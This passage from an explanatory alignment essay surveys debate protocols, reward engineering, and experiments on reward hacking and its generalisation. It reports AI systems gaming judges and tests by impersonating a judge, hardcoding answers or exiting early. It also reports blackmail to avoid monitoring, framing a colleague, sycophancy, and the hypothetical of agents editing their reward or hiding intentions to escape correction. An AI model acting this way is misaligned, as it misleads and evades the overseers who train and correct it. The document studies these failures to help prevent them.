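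Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that benefited from debate, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its claims without checking them. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution for itself 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% under debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the experiment didn't use the judges' verdicts to train anything.

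A Google DeepMind team did train on such verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Rohin Shah, who had commented on the republished essay, was a co-author. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

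Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth for longer, and the solver's accuracy held up. The difference in peak accuracy was smaller: 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

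The critic could also hack the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. This kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. They also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When Kenton's team trained a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly, although a similar critic trained just to classify solutions learned to do so accurately.

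These results support debate as a way to make a weak judge harder to exploit, at least in mathematics. They are less relevant to the difficulty the essay raises. A critic can show from the text alone that a mathematical solution is wrong, however the solver found it, but a copied picture is bad because of where it came from, which may not be visible in the picture itself.

### Obfuscated arguments

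Honesty may not be the winning strategy in a debate, even with a perfect judge, because an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, in debates between people about physics questions. It became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and the judge will reject the claim only if someone produces a factor. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts that each range contains none. Its opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows that at least one assertion is false. To find out which one, the opponent would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. If it guesses, it will almost certainly challenge a true assertion and lose. The dishonest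 debater doesn't need to know where the factor is either, so access to its thoughts wouldn't help the opponent.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is, it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong.

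The protocol accepts an argument only if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims would not overturn the conclusion. The argument about the million ranges fails this test, because tiny doubts about each range can add up to a large doubt about whether the number has a factor. It would fail even if the number were prime, so the protocol rejects some true conclusions along with some false ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected an error in the original definition of this stability condition. Under the corrected theorem, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

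*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much work even stable arguments can require. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and a debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the debater counted as support don't support it, so an opponent who picks one of those papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim. If the debater instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and the opponent can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

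When each subclaim rests on a further argument, these chances multiply. At one in four per level, the chance of following a lie all the way to the bottom is about one in a thousand after five levels and one in a million after ten. Debate still takes far less work than checking everything, since if each claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are about 9.5 billion at the fifth level. Li and colleagues proved that no debate protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Further progress would require some assumption about how human judgments relate to one another.

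### Judging without an answer key

The mathematical guarantees also assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) constructs learning problems in which a few misjudged debates cause a much larger number of wrong answers. These are worst cases, but they show why the accuracy of real judges matters.

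Neither of the 2026 debate experiments tested debate on work without an answer key, where trainers would most need it. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder on such work than in mathematics to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. Elasky and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a critic could still help by pointing to something specific, such as a confounding factor in a proposed experiment, that the judge can check more easily than the whole proposal.

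They also advise trainers to measure in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at telling good work from bad. This requires examples whose quality is already known, and there may be few of these for tasks that people can't evaluate reliably.

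## Whether a good reward is necessary or sufficient

Christiano ends the essay by claiming that unless we solve the reward engineering problem, we probably can't use reinforcement learning to train robustly beneficial agents. He also claims that a solution would let us attack the whole alignment problem. Both claims are about the reward, regardless of whether the overseer H comes from amplification, debate or something else.

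### Training without a reward

In a comment on the republished essay, Rohin Shah agreed that a good reward is necessary for iterated amplification as researchers would build it today. The step that trains the next model from the overseer relies on optimization, and optimization needs a reward signal. Shah added that researchers may be able to avoid the reward engineering problem by moving away from optimization or using a technique other than iterated amplification, but expected a good solution to be very useful even then.

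Supervised learning is one possible way around the problem. In the 2018 amplification experiment, the model learned to predict the team's answers and never received a reward. Wei Dai asked Christiano what reinforcement learning would add. People usually choose reinforcement learning because they can't demonstrate a task, because evaluating takes less effort than demonstrating, or because they want the system to outperform its demonstrators. None of these reasons seemed to apply when the overseer could already do the task at the level the trainer wanted.

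Christiano replied that he didn't see how a system trained only by supervised learning could be competitive, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. He also thought supervised learning would remove only part of the need for informed oversight. The overseer would no longer need to know everything the agent knows in order to set a good objective, but would still need that knowledge to make sure sophisticated reasoning inside the trained model didn't lead to bad behaviour in unusual situations.

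Today's language models first learn to predict text, and later learn from rewards. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this makes language models safer than agents that learn mainly from rewards. In his view, the models' abilities come overwhelmingly from predicting text, and they inherit much of their behaviour from the people who wrote it. But he sees a small and growing amount of ruthless behaviour as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities. If he is right, Christiano's claim becomes more relevant to language models as developers rely more on rewards.

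### Outer and inner alignment

The usual objection to the claim that a good reward is sufficient relies on the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding an objective, such as a reward, that would lead to good results if a system optimized it. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. The reward engineering problem is close to outer alignment.

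In Byrnes's example of an outer alignment failure, a user asks an AI system to improve their fitness, and the reward depends on their heart rate, sleep and step count. The system could earn more reward by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. An overseer who saw this could fix the problem by giving the system a low reward.

Inner alignment can fail even when every reward is correct. Suppose an office robot earns a reward exactly when it throws away rubbish. During training, all the rubbish is on the floor, and there is nothing else on the floor. A robot whose goal is to throw away rubbish and a robot whose goal is to clear the floor will earn the same rewards, so training could produce either. The difference won't show until someone leaves a bag on the floor and the second robot throws it away.

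Byrnes points to people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would activate the brain's reward system, but these people act on values they have already learned. Some even change the reward to suit their values, for example by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant. This is good for the person, but a programmer would have reason to worry about an AI agent that edited its own reward.

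The same training can also teach language models different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents, with each model's documents discussing a different specification of how it should behave. They then gave both models identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values.

The objection shows that a good reward isn't sufficient by itself. Christiano claimed only that a solution to reward engineering "could be leveraged into an attack on the whole value alignment problem", and he had already set aside rare catastrophes. But the essay doesn't explain how much of the alignment problem would remain.

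It can also be hard to tell which part a failure belongs to. For example, Dai worried that training might stumble on a flaw in H without the agent ever planning to exploit it, and tentatively called this an outer alignment problem.

Evan Hubinger had suggested checking each new model with a strengthened earlier one. He expected the most dangerous attacks to come from the model rather than the training process, which would be much less intelligent. Dai answered that even an unintelligent process could find every attack if it had enough computing power. Dai added that future training methods might be smarter and change models in sudden jumps, leaving no earlier model close enough to check the new one. Hubinger said such jumps would be surprising.

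Hubinger and Dai eventually realized they had different schemes in mind. Hubinger's model would learn its answers by supervised learning, with oversight as a separate check. Dai was thinking of a model that also learned its answers from rewards, which Dai took to be Christiano's plan. Dai was much more optimistic about Hubinger's scheme because it offers fewer rewards to exploit. Hubinger was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up supervised learning.

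### Low-stakes alignment

In "Low-stakes alignment" (2021), Christiano described more precisely when a good objective would be enough. In a low-stakes situation, no small set of decisions makes much difference, and the outcome depends on the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if the AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

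The office robot's mistake is tolerable because the stakes are low. The robot throws away a bag, gets a low reward and begins to learn the difference between bags and rubbish. It will make more mistakes in new situations, but if each one does little harm and training continues, the total harm stays small.

Christiano states this goal mathematically for a system that makes T decisions. Any one decision can change expected utility by at most ρ, and the system makes k further decisions before it can learn from a given one. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T).

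For example, let ρ = 1, k = 10 and the constant be 1. T decisions put at most T units of utility at stake, and the system may lose at most 10√T of them. After 100 decisions, the limit is 100 units, which is the most that could be at stake, so it guarantees nothing. After 10,000 decisions it is 1,000 units, or 10% of that maximum, and after a million it is 10,000 units, or 1%. But if one decision could do as much damage as 10,000 ordinary ones, ρ would be 10,000, and the limit after a million decisions would be 100 million units, a hundred times the most that a million ordinary decisions could put at stake.

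To see why a perfect objective would achieve this goal, let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves in an aligned way from then on. Let yₜ be its actual output and yₜ* the aligned one. The loss in expected utility from that decision is Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ). Continuing in an aligned way after yₜ means choosing the aligned output at the next step, so Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). When the losses from all the decisions are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the difference between an aligned system's total utility and the actual system's.

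If trainers could compute U, they could use it as the objective, and training would directly reduce these losses. The proof that the total loss grows no faster than √T requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, so that moving downhill leads to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions.

Christiano still expected something similar to hold for neural networks. If training can't find the best possible network, unaligned systems are limited too. A satisfactory alignment method also has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and most of the argument depends on that explanation. The experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory, though he was prepared to change his mind. He acknowledged that nobody can compute U exactly, because some consequences take years to appear. A more realistic goal is to do as well as an aligned system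 in expectation.

AI can still do harm when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, those steps could still add up to a much worse situation. Overseers would therefore still need the information the model has.

Christiano wanted to work on this case first because solving it would be real progress, and anyone who got stuck would at least be stuck on an easier problem. He knew how to define this case precisely, but not the problem of catastrophes. He also expected a good objective to help with catastrophes by giving researchers a standard for testing systems.

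He considered the term "outer alignment" too vague for this purpose. Someone who assumes that models generalize correctly whenever the objective is good could overlook how models generalize from questions people can evaluate to questions people can't.

Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that stakes will stay low. If an agent copies itself to another computer or edits its reward function, it may be too late to correct it. A capable enough planner would also treat correction by its programmers as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions until the programmers could no longer stop it. Even with a perfect objective, trainers would need some other way to keep an agent from doing irreversible damage before they could retrain it.

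### What a reward is for

Alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the plan of finding a good objective and then getting an agent to pursue it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he argues that both steps are unnecessary and may be harder than alignment itself.

Turner's main example is an agent meant to make diamonds. An agent that cares about diamonds looks for plans that produce them, while one that cares about an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds its plans will produce looks for high estimates, including mistaken ones. Turner is 95% confident that any such evaluation would have flaws that a superintelligent agent could exploit. Successful inner alignment would then produce an agent that is always trying to trick its evaluator. He notes that nobody has found a safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a single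 strawberry. He takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the search for a flawless evaluation, and not only in the complexity of human values.

Turner thinks of reward as a tool for shaping an agent. When an agent earns a reward for putting away trash, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so. He argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward generally doesn't become the agent's goal, and later specified that he meant model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it plan using a model of the world. On this view, a reward could give the wrong score to plans the agent never tries and still produce an agent with good values.

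Christiano's essay sets a stricter standard, requiring the agent's best strategy to be good whether or not training finds it. Turner is right that this may be stricter than training requires. But training does find flaws, as in the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the solver trained without a critic soon learned to exploit the judge. On Turner's own account, training will strengthen an exploit once the agent tries it and earns a high reward.

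Turner also suggested an experiment on whether correct labels are enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the incorrect ones, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained the model on them without the instruction to cheat.

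The model then cheated more often on new, similar problems than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training data, it cheated less. They think the difference came from the reasoning that accompanied the honest answers. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, so training reinforced both the honest answers and the habit of thinking about the tests. The effect depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same data, though still more than when the instruction was left in.

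These labels were perfect only for the final answers, whereas Christiano's overseer evaluates the whole transcript and could mark down suspicious reasoning. The researchers also didn't test whether further training with rewards that penalized each new case of cheating would remove the habit, as Christiano's low-stakes argument would predict. They don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

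Byrnes thinks researchers pay too little attention to rewards. He notes that a game-playing program that gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning, and that reversing the signs makes it very good at losing, so a tiny piece of code has an enormous effect on behaviour. Yet he expects a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning to spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He wants "reward function design" to become a research field.

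Byrnes points out that a penalty for bad behaviour is really a penalty for getting caught. Christiano's picture-copying agent, for example, escapes punishment because its copying goes undetected. Byrnes hopes to learn from the human brain, whose innate rewards lead at least some people to feel compassion and follow norms. He has hypotheses about how this works but no finished design, and says it would also be useful to learn that no suitable reward exists.

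Like Turner, Byrnes distinguishes an agent's reward from its goals. But he is mainly concerned with future agents that learn most of what they know from rewards, and he expects the wrong reward to make them indifferent to whether people live or die. Turner's hope that an imperfect reward can be good enough seems easier to defend for language models, which learn a lot about human behaviour before they receive any rewards.

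### How the effects of training spread

Recent experiments show that a flawed reward can affect much more than the task it applies to. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could earn rewards by exiting the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and the instructions hinted at these tricks.

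The researchers then measured misalignment in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged these results with eight scores from an automated audit, with higher numbers meaning more misalignment. Five models that learned to cheat, and did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training, scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes showed no comparable rise in misalignment.

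The reward alone didn't determine this outcome. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from changing the instructions this way in the models it tested.

They also tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model then expressed this belief and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat, four models trained this way scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

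In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a milder case of reward hacking spreading to other behavior. Training a model only to exploit a reward for code raised its sycophancy by 22.5%, although it earned no reward for agreeing with users. A detector trained to recognize exploits in one area also helped suppress them in others.

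Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training examples, but it may not. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing people in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included thoughtful reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data of this kind, to about 1%.

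These gains did not carry over to separate automated audits, so training directly on cases like the test had made the model look safer than it was. A different dataset, in which the model advised users facing their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth as much data and also improved the audit results. Most of these experiments used supervised learning, but the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same situations with suitable rewards.

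Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Similar improvements survived later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it. They say developers will also have to make the rewards consistent with the values they want to teach.
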